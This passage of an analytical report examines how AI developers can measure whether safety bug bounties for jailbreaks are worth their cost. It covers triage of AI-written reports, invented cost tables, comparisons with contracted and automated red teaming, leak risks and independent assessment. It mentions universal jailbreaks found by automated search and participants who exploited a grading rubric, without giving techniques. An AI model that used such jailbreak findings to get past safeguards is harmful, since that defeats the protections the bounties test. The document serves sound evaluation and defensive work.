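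A link between bounties and breaches could have other explanations. Breaches may lead firms to adopt bounties, as Sridhar and Ng assumed when they used publicised breaches to predict new programmes. Firms with bounties may also notice and disclose more of their breaches. A convincing study would have to rule out both, for instance by comparing firms with similar histories and using breach counts that don't depend on voluntary disclosure.

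Bounties could also change how firms behave. In a theoretical model from *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024), vendors with bounties release software earlier, with more potential flaws. In a model from *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* (2026), bounties improve security overall by turning some would-be attackers into helpers, but the remaining attackers may try harder. That paper also mentions critics' worry that firms with bounties become complacent about their own protection. Neither model measures how often bounties backfire in these ways.

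*Crowdsourcing from Hackers* also reports actual breach counts. Firms with bounties had nine major breaches in 2019 and eight during the COVID-19 outbreak, while the number at other firms rose from 71 to 97. If breaches had grown at the same rate at firms with bounties, those firms would have had about 12, so the actual number was 35% lower. But the 95% interval runs from 76% lower to 77% higher, and the counts aren't adjusted for differences between the firms. They are compatible with bounties preventing most breaches or making them more common.

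Industry claims are even weaker. *The Curious Case of Hacker Bug Bounties* (Honea, 2018), a post on the website of the insurance software company Guidewire, reports that companies with bounties or other channels for reporting flaws tend to have lower risk than their peers, but it gives no figures or method for the comparison. Even if the claim is true, the bounties may not be the cause, because companies that already take security seriously may be more likely to open one.

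An AI developer can check whether its bounty has the side effects that these models predict. It could compare, before and after the bounty opens, how many hours its own testers work and how long it tests each AI model before launch. If either falls, the bounty may be finding some flaws that the developer would previously have caught itself.

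## Weighing the cost against other ways to find flaws

Rewards are the easiest cost of a bounty to count, but they may not be the largest. The prizes in OpenAI's 2022 feedback contest were worth $10,000, and people sent in 1,500 entries. If each entry took half an hour to read and a reader's time cost $100 an hour, the reading cost $75,000. The invented programme's $600,000 might break down like this:

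| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 24 valid reports at an average of $8,750 | $210,000 |
| Triage | 300 reports, 4 hours each, $150 an hour | $180,000 |
| Engineering | 15 flaws, 60 hours each, $150 an hour | $135,000 |
| Platform fees | One year | $45,000 |
| Vetting, legal work and test copies | One year | $30,000 |

The red teams also found six of the 15 flaws, so the developer would have paid to fix those anyway. Subtracting the $54,000 for those fixes would lower the cost of the bounty slightly. The rewards for the six flaws still count as a cost of the bounty, because nobody would have paid them without it.

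Wages understate what a developer gives up when staff run a bounty instead of doing other safety work. Rethink Priorities lists the organisers' time among the most significant downsides of a trial bounty. In the invented programme, triage and engineering take 2,100 hours. If the same people could produce one additional durable fix every 350 hours through their own testing and repairs, they would produce six in that time, as many as the bounty did, and the developer would not have to pay rewards.

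### AI-written reports in 2025 and 2026

Triage costs depend heavily on the share of reports that are valid, and AI-written reports have changed that share. The best public record comes from curl, a free data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. Its bounty ran from April 2019 to January 2026 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, according to curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg. That is about $1,150 per flaw. An outside fund paid the rewards for years and HackerOne hosted the programme for free, so curl mainly contributed its maintainers' time.

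In earlier years, more than 15% of reports to curl described real flaws. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, so the maintainers went from reading fewer than seven reports per real flaw to more than 20. Pesoli and colleagues assume that an expert takes between half an hour and two hours to check a report, at $100 to $250 an hour, which puts the cost at $50 to $500 per report. At the low end, the cost of checking reports rose from less than about $330 per real flaw to more than $1,000. At the high end, it rose from less than about $3,300 to more than $10,000.

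Going by Stenberg's count of 81 by mid-2025, the bounty found about one real flaw a month both before and after that point. But in one week of December 2025, twelve reports arrived on HackerOne and none identified a real flaw, as Stenberg (2025) wrote in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*. The Linux news site LWN describes milder remedies he had already tried. A form asking reporters to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting they used AI. People he banned could open new accounts, and shaming them in public helped only somewhat.

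Reports fell sharply but briefly after curl stopped paying. From March 2026 they came in at about double the 2025 rate, and 15–16% were real, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Most reporters still used AI. AI tools improved over the same months, and maintainers of more than 20 other projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend, so these figures don't show that ending the rewards got rid of the junk. Rewards can't fully explain the earlier flood either, because Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties and had no meaningful rise in reports while curl's rose sharply, according to HackerOne's figures.

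The good reports then became a burden too. By May, curl was receiving more than one a day, and Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them. In July, the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports. Stenberg (2026) writes that no emergency arose, although he couldn't yet know whether attackers had benefited. The release planned for October fixed 22 flaws. One was high-severity, and an Anthropic researcher had found it with the company's scanner and reported it without a reward. From 26 October, curl asked people to report less serious flaws in public, where others could help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers more time to exploit those flaws.

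GitHub (2026), which hosts software projects, restructured its bounty in July to deal with a growing queue of reports. An invitation-only tier now pays $30,000 or more for a critical flaw. The public tier pays a fixed $10,000 for one, down from a range of $20,000 to $30,000 or more, and its rewards fell by at least half at every severity, as The Hacker News reported in *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Newcomers can submit up to four reports while they build a record. GitHub published no report counts with the changes, so outsiders can't judge whether the changes worked.

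Limits on newcomers could also make a programme miss real findings. Hata, Guo and Babar (2017), in *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs*, studied 2,504 people who contributed to 82 bounties. About 60% of them had earned only one reward, and the least active 80% supplied 36% of all rewarded reports.

A narrower scope also saves triage time, but an AI developer can't copy all of GitHub's exclusions. In May, GitHub listed prompt injection as the user's responsibility when it comes through content the user chose to give an AI tool. With that rule, a bounty for AI agents would reject many of the reports it exists to collect.

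Google went further on 1 October 2026, when it stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) attributes the decision to a surge of invalid AI-generated reports. Google said the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid but gave no figures, and it promised an update in early 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* reports that Intel has also suspended a bounty but hasn't confirmed that AI-written reports were the reason.

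Worthless reports and an excess of valid ones need different remedies. A developer can discourage worthless reports by requiring a working demonstration or by limiting submissions from people with poor records. For jailbreaks, it can run the submitted prompts on a test copy of the model and grade the answers automatically, which is much cheaper than having an expert read unfamiliar code. Staff would still need to review high-scoring submissions, since participants in Anthropic's first trial learned to exploit the grading rubric.

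When valid reports arrive faster than engineers can fix them, another report helps only if it describes a worse flaw than those already in the queue. If 30 arrive each month and engineers can fix 20, 120 will be waiting after a year, and a new report will wait six months. The developer would then do better to move money from rewards to engineering. It can't simply leave the repairs to AI, because in tests by the security company 1Password, 49.3% of AI-written patches left at least one way to exploit the flaw, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*.

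To tell the two problems apart, a developer should record the hours it spends on valid reports, the hours it spends on invalid ones, and the age of every valid report that is still open.

### The cost of a prevented incident

The invented programme's $600,000 comes to $2,000 per report, $25,000 per valid report, $40,000 per distinct flaw and $100,000 for each of the six durable fixes of additional flaws. By the latest estimate, those six fixes together prevent one misuse incident a year, which would cost $600,000.

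That estimate relies on weak values for two factors in the effect formula: 0.33 for U, the chance of malicious use, and a guess of 0.5 for R, the chance that the user had no other route. A sceptic could reasonably use 0.05 for U, which is still within its 95% interval, and assume that 70% of malicious users would have found another route, so that R is 0.3. The programme then prevents

6 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.09

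incidents a year, at about $6.7 million each.

The table varies one input at a time from the sceptic's estimate. The ranges for A and F are the 95% intervals calculated earlier, and the others are guesses.

| Input | Range | Cost per prevented incident |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $300,000 to $1.2 million | $3.3 million to $13.3 million |
| A: share of flaws that are additional | 84% to 32% | $4.8 million to $12.5 million |
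| F: share of fixes that hold | 93% to 30% | $4.8 million to $14.8 million |
| U: chance of malicious use | 33% to 0.5% | $1.0 million to $67 million |
| R: chance of no other route | 100% to 0.1% | $2.0 million to $2 billion |

If an average incident does $50 million of harm, the programme is worth its cost for every value of A, F and total cost in the table, but not for the lowest values of U and R. If an average incident does $500,000 of harm, the programme is not worth its cost for any of the values. Better estimates of A or F could change whether the programme is worthwhile only if the harm is between about $5 million and $15 million. The result therefore usually depends on the harm per incident and R, although A and F are much easier for a developer to measure.

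A developer can at least find out whether R is close to zero by hiring testers to attempt the same harmful tasks with other companies' models, using any jailbreaks they can find or buy. FAR.AI's automated search found a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for about $58. If Grok helps with a task as well as the developer's model does, fixing a jailbreak of the developer's model will rarely stop anyone. R could be much higher for tasks that only the best-defended models can do.

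### Harms that a bounty can cause

With only 0.09 incidents prevented a year, a harm as small as one additional incident every 11 years would cancel out the benefit.

Leaks are the most obvious risk. If a bounty has 100 participants and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking a working jailbreak during the year, the chance of at least one leak is nearly 10%. Most leaks might do no damage, but one that spreads widely could cause several incidents. Jailbreaks can also leak through the reporting system. Stenberg complains that GitHub emails the full text of each vulnerability report and provides no way to turn this off. Before opening a bounty, a developer should trace where a submitted jailbreak will go, including notifications, backups and the platform's staff.

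Bounties also teach people to attack models, a skill they can use for misuse as well as safety work. Hata and colleagues asked seven active bounty hunters whether they had the option of selling flaws on black or grey markets. One said yes, if the price was high enough. That person was among the three who concentrated on particular products and typically spent days on each flaw. Seven people are too few to estimate how common this is, but people who spend more time on each flaw may be more tempted to sell. A developer that chooses participants by lottery could check whether those it invited later misuse its ordinary products more often than those it turned away.

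False confidence is harder to notice. A developer that receives few reports may decide that its safeguards are strong and cut its own testing. In the invented programme, the red teams found 14 flaws that the bounty missed. If the developer halved the red teams' work and their findings fell in proportion, it would miss seven of those flaws. If two-thirds of fixes held, it would lose about five durable fixes, nearly as many as the bounty adds.

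### Comparing methods on equal budgets

In 2013, Finifter and colleagues found that the browser bounty programmes for Chromium and Mozilla were both economically efficient compared with hiring full-time security researchers, as Hata and colleagues report. This supports bounties, but it doesn't settle whether a developer should run one now, because triage has become more expensive for some programmes and a salaried researcher is no longer the only alternative.

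Automated search can be very cheap. Pesoli and colleagues discuss an Anthropic campaign of 1,000 runs that cost less than $20,000 and produced "several dozen" findings. That is at most about $833 per finding if there were 24 and $417 if there were 48, before the cost of confirming them. One run that found a flaw in OpenBSD cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the total should include the failed runs, just as an assessment of a bounty should include the reports that didn't win.

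Checking an AI model's bug reports can cost as much as the search that produced them. When Claude Opus 4.6 searched Firefox, Anthropic submitted 112 reports, and 22 described real vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that a similar campaign might cost $227 to $909 per real vulnerability for the search and $255 to $2,545 for the checking. These estimates are illustrations based on assumed prices and hours, and they exclude the cost of repairs. Neither the estimates nor the 2013 study shows which method would find the jailbreaks that an AI developer's other methods miss.

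The developer can compare a bounty with contracted and automated red teaming by spending the same amount on each to attack the same frozen copy of the AI system.

1. **Set the budget.** Each method gets the same sum, perhaps $300,000, and the same three months. The sum covers rewards or wages, computing power, setup, failed attempts and the staff time needed to check reports. The developer pays for repairs from a separate fund.
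2. **Spend the prize money.** If nobody wins the top prize, the organisers divide it among the best partial results. Otherwise the bounty would cost less than the other methods and the budgets would not be equal.
3. **Match, fix and retest.** The groups work separately and judges match their findings blind, as in the overlap test. The same engineers then fix every distinct flaw, and testers try fresh variants.
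4. **Count what each method adds.** The main result is the number of durable fixes that the other two methods did not supply.

An invented comparison could produce these results:

| Method | Durable fixes | Not supplied by the others | Cost of each such fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | 8 | 3 | $100,000 |
| Contracted red team | 6 | 1 | $300,000 |
| Automated red team | 8 | 5 | $60,000 |

Together, the three methods supplied 15 different durable fixes. The developer could save $300,000 by dropping the contracted team and lose only one fix. But it shouldn't add up the third column to decide whether to drop two methods at once. For the bounty and the contracted team, that sum is four, but dropping both would lose seven fixes, because both methods had supplied the same three fixes that the automated team missed. The developer should therefore also publish the total for each pair of methods: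 14 for the bounty and the automated team, 12 for the contracted and automated teams, and 10 for the bounty and the contracted team.

The last column doesn't show where to spend additional money either, because an automated team with twice the computing power may mostly find the same flaws. To check, the developer can add the bounty's $300,000 to the automated team's budget and let the team continue on the frozen copy. If that leads to more than three further durable fixes, the money would be better spent on the automated team than on the bounty.

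One comparison is unlikely to be conclusive. Eight fixes came from the bounty alone or the automated team alone. If each of those fixes was equally likely to come from either source, a split at least as uneven as five to three would happen 73% of the time. The result could also depend on which contractor the developer hired. The developer should repeat the comparison on several systems with different contractors, and rerun the automated part most often because automated red teams are improving.

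### Rules for keeping, redesigning or closing a bounty

A developer should choose its decision rules before the first report arrives, while nobody knows which rule would favour the bounty. The thresholds below are examples for a programme like the invented one, not industry standards.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Prevented harm exceeds the full cost on the developer's main estimate, and no other method would supply more durable fixes for the same money | Keep the bounty and repeat the comparison in a year |
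| Fewer than 5% of reports are valid for two quarters in a row | Require working demonstrations and limit submissions from people with poor records |
| More than half of valid reports are still open after 60 days | Cap new reports and move reward money to engineering |
| Participants find fewer than half of the planted flaws, or skilled participants work fewer than 500 hours a year | Raise the reward or recruit people directly, and draw no conclusion about safety |
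| Two well-attended rounds produce no additional durable fixes, or another method would supply more for the same money in two comparisons | Stop paying rewards |
| A participant leaks a jailbreak that works on the live system | Suspend the bounty until the developer has fixed the flaw and found the source of the leak |

The rule on worthless reports doesn't apply to the invented programme, because 8% of its reports are valid. Under the sceptic's estimate, the developer would keep the bounty only if an average incident causes more than $6.7 million in harm and the money would not be better spent on another method.

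A bounty meant for continuous assessment can succeed without finding any flaws, so its cost has to be judged differently. The developer could compare the cost of an hour of skilled attack through the bounty with a contractor's hourly rate. Anthropic paid out about $20 per estimated hour in its first trial. Even if only a fifth of those hours came from skilled people, that is about $100 per skilled hour, which is still cheap. The comparison should also include triage and other running costs.

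A developer can stop paying rewards and still accept reports. After the curl project stopped paying, it learned of its most serious flaw in years. People may be less willing to do free work for a company than for a volunteer project, but an open reporting channel costs little to run if the developer can filter out junk reports.

Someone outside the team that runs the bounty should apply the rules, and the developer should decide beforehand what to do if the evidence is inconclusive. It could allow one more round with a larger budget, then close the programme unless the result meets the standard for keeping it. For a biology bounty, it might instead keep the programme open by default, since the harm from wrongly closing it could far outweigh the expense of another year of rewards.

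## Publishing the study so that outsiders can check it

Someone outside the bounty team can apply the decision rules fairly and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the developer has already chosen which reports count. The developer sets the scope, judges validity, grades the answers and holds the records. It also benefits from a reassuring result. For example, Anthropic listed the bounty among its safeguards in its 2025 safeguards report and among its defences against chemical and biological weapons in its February 2026 risk report.

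A developer can also present almost any result as a success. If participants find nothing, it can say its safeguards are strong, and if they find a lot, it can say the bounty was productive. Anthropic's programme page calls its earlier bounties "successful" without explaining what would have counted as failure.

### What participants may disclose

Anthropic lets participants say publicly that the programme exists and that they take part in it. Without permission, they may not disclose jailbreaks, even resolved ones, or the test questions, classifiers, models, names of other participants or "any other information related to the Program". Read literally, that last item includes how many hours someone worked and why Anthropic rejected their report. Anthropic judges submissions by its "sole criteria and discretion", and its page mentions no appeal.

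The ban could also leave other companies exposed, because a participant who finds that a jailbreak of Claude also works on a rival's model needs Anthropic's consent before warning the rival. Anthropic may share or publish anything participants submit, so it could release figures about the programme without asking them.

OpenAI also rewards partial successes in its biology bounty at its discretion and requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Its July 2026 announcement doesn't specify what the agreement covers, so outsiders can't tell whether participants may discuss resolved jailbreaks.

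Secrecy weakens an ordinary check on unfair judging. *Making Markets for Information Security* (2022) points out that a company that underpays one researcher risks losing others who hear about it. They are less likely to hear about it if researchers have signed nondisclosure agreements. The same paper notes that companies may avoid disclosing even resolved flaws to protect their reputation, so outsiders can't assume that companies always keep flaws secret for security reasons.

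Developers have good security reasons to keep some details secret. Three of the fixes in the invented programme failed against new variants of the original attacks, so publishing those attacks would give malicious users something to modify. Details of the classifiers could help them too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two general reasons for withholding safety information: it could help malicious actors, or it could be commercially sensitive, like details of computing power or training.

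Neither reason justifies withholding most of the figures that outsiders need. Knowing how many reports a developer rejected doesn't help anyone break its safeguards, and Anthropic has already published the number of participants, hours and queries for some of its trials. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that without such figures from OpenAI, outsiders can't distinguish robust safeguards from low participation or strict judging. The post also recommends that developers publish examples of accepted and rejected submissions, with the reasons and rewards, in as much detail as is safe. Those examples would also help researchers avoid working on flaws that don't qualify.

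### Figures that don't help attackers

The invented programme could publish this summary after fixing its flaws. The figures for participants, effort, rejections and repair times are new inventions.

| Figure | Result | What it helps outsiders judge |
|---|---|---|
| Active participants | 110 | Whether enough people tried |
| Effort | 2,600 hours, including 700 by experienced participants; 180,000 queries | Whether capable people tried for long enough |
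| Reports by outcome | 24 valid, describing 15 distinct flaws; 210 not reproducible; 66 out of scope | Whether strict judging or a narrow scope explains a low count |
| Overlap | Red teams also found 6 of the 15 flaws | What the bounty added |
| Days to repair | Median 8, longest 45 | How long attackers could have used each flaw |
| Retests of additional flaws | All 9 fixes blocked the original attack; 6 also blocked fresh variants | Whether the fixes hold |
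| Cost | $600,000, including $210,000 in rewards | Whether another method would be cheaper |
| Disputed rejections | 14, of which an outside assessor would have accepted 2 | Whether the developer judged fairly |

The developer should also publish the refusal rates for harmless requests before and after the fixes. It should keep secret the attacks, the test questions, and which questions were easiest to get the model to answer. It should delay publishing any figure that reveals an unfixed flaw, because attackers would then know to look for it.

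Counting out-of-scope reports separately matters because developers often exclude jailbreaks. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies and reported acceptance rates of 27% for jailbreaks, 71% for prompt injection and 90% for model extraction (copying a model by querying it). A developer could report few valid flaws only because its rules exclude most of the dangerous ones.

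The rules can also change during a study. Piao and colleagues found 205 changes to AI-related rules at 48 companies, mostly by comparing archived copies of the companies' policies. A developer should publish a dated copy of every version of its rules, so that outsiders can tell whether a drop in valid reports followed a change in scope.

Clear rules also affect who takes part. Piao and colleagues review earlier research, which found that slow responses, disputes over severity and limited feedback frustrated bug hunters, and that terms were often ambiguous. They also cite calls for standard report formats, legal protection for researchers, and ways to pass reports along the supply chain. A standard format would make companies' bounties easier to compare, and legal protection would help outsiders test published results on the live product.

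Google has shown that a large company can publish much of this for ordinary security flaws. Wang and colleagues report that Google paid 632 researchers from 68 countries in 2023, and that most reports did not lead to a product bug. They also describe how they assembled their data, so that other programmes can repeat the method. But the underlying records are private, so outsiders can't check the counts.

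### What to register before the study

Registering a study means giving a dated plan to someone the developer doesn't control before the first report arrives. Without a registered plan, the developer can choose the most flattering analysis afterwards. In the invented programme, the choice of matching rule alone can change the number of additional flaws from 4 to 14. A developer that tested seven independent measures at the usual 5% threshold would have a 30% chance of at least one significant result even if the bounty had no effect.

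The plan should include:

- the bounty's purpose and the main measure of success
- the comparison period, the internal teams' budget and the rule for matching flaws
- the questions, the pass mark and the grounds for excluding a report
- the closing date, the planned analysis and the smallest effect that would justify the cost
- the decision rules and the date by which the developer will publish, whatever the result

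The developer can't publish hazardous questions in advance, but it can prove later that it didn't change them. It puts them in a sealed file with some random text, gives the assessor a copy and publishes the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. The random text stops outsiders from checking guesses about the contents against the hash. The developer can publish the rest of the plan from the start.

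Some changes to the study plan will be unavoidable, for instance if the developer replaces the model halfway through. The developer should date and explain each change, and record what staff already knew about the results at the time. Where possible, the final publication should give the result under both the old and new plans.

### What an assessor should see in full

An independent assessor needs the material that the developer can't publish. This includes all reports, even rejected ones, the correspondence about them, and the internal teams' findings with their dates. The assessor also needs the payment records, the repair history and access to the frozen copies. They should rerun some of the retests and check that the live products use the safeguards that participants attacked. No result from Anthropic's bounty would have applied to the contractor platforms that The Next Web described,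 because the company's blocking classifiers did not run there.

Some wrong rejections will go undisputed, because many people won't bother to dispute a decision. Suppose the assessor rereads a random 60 of the invented programme's 262 undisputed rejections and agrees with all of them. At 95% confidence, the developer could still have wrongly rejected up to 11 of the 262, nearly half the number of reports it accepted. Reading all 262 at half an hour each would take 131 hours, which seems worthwhile.

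The assessor should be free to contact participants, including those who gave up, and the developer should waive the confidentiality agreement for those conversations. The assessor should also publish how often the people matching and judging reports agreed. Piao and colleagues did this for their classification of policies, reporting that two of them coded the same 100 passages with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

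METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, already handles secret material in similar reviews. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted within the organisation. When METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report, it saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that the public version omits, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence. A bounty assessor could do the same, but would also need the raw records, since a finished report may leave out the submissions that matter most.

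Payment can compromise an assessor too. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluation work, though AI companies give it access and tokens for running their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it but acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Until such funding exists, a developer could agree to a fixed fee before the study and let a third party choose the assessor. The assessor should hold no shares in the developer.

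### Whether the new evaluators would see bounty data

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic has come closer to keeping that promise. Six METR employees now have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly.

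METR could probably see the bounty's records, though NDTV doesn't mention them. METR's access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Participants attack a separate test copy, so their reports are unlikely to count as customer data. But METR couldn't check whether customers had used a flaw before someone reported it, because that would require searching customers' conversations. It could therefore verify the counts of additional flaws and durable fixes more easily than an estimate of misuse.

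METR may not be looking at the bounty either. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, which concern a model's own aims rather than misuse by outsiders. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is the evaluator whose subject is closest to the bounty. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and the same chapter of the February report included the bounty. But SecureBio has the lowest of three tiers of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture's work will include testing safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), but the partnership is at an early stage.

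OpenAI's evaluators are less likely to see bounty data. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will receive some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. The four agreements cover the behaviour of OpenAI's models and its tests of that behaviour, but not bounties. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these short pilots give evaluators much less than employee-level access, partly because OpenAI limits whom they can talk to.

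One of OpenAI's terms would still suit a bounty study. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but can't do so merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Another term would be a problem, because Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A triage worker who thought that managers had rejected good reports might therefore have to provide documents before an assessor could publish the allegation.

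### Questions to ask of a published claim

The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's first classifier trial is a good test case because the researchers published enough detail to answer most of the questions below.

1. What counted as success? Answers to all ten questions, each scoring at least half as well as an unguarded model's.
2. Who tried, and for how long? 183 active participants, for an estimated 4,720 hours, which is too little to rule out one success per 1,575 hours.
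3. What did the developer leave out? One apparent universal jailbreak, which exploited a mistake in Anthropic's setup.
4. Could the developer have released the system that participants attacked? No, because it refused too much ordinary traffic.
5. Who judged the reports? The researchers who ran the trial also decided which reports to exclude.
6. What would have happened without the bounty? The trial had no such comparison, so its result is evidence about the classifiers and not about the bounty's effect on risk.

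A fairer version of the claim would mention the excluded report and say that the system was too strict to release.
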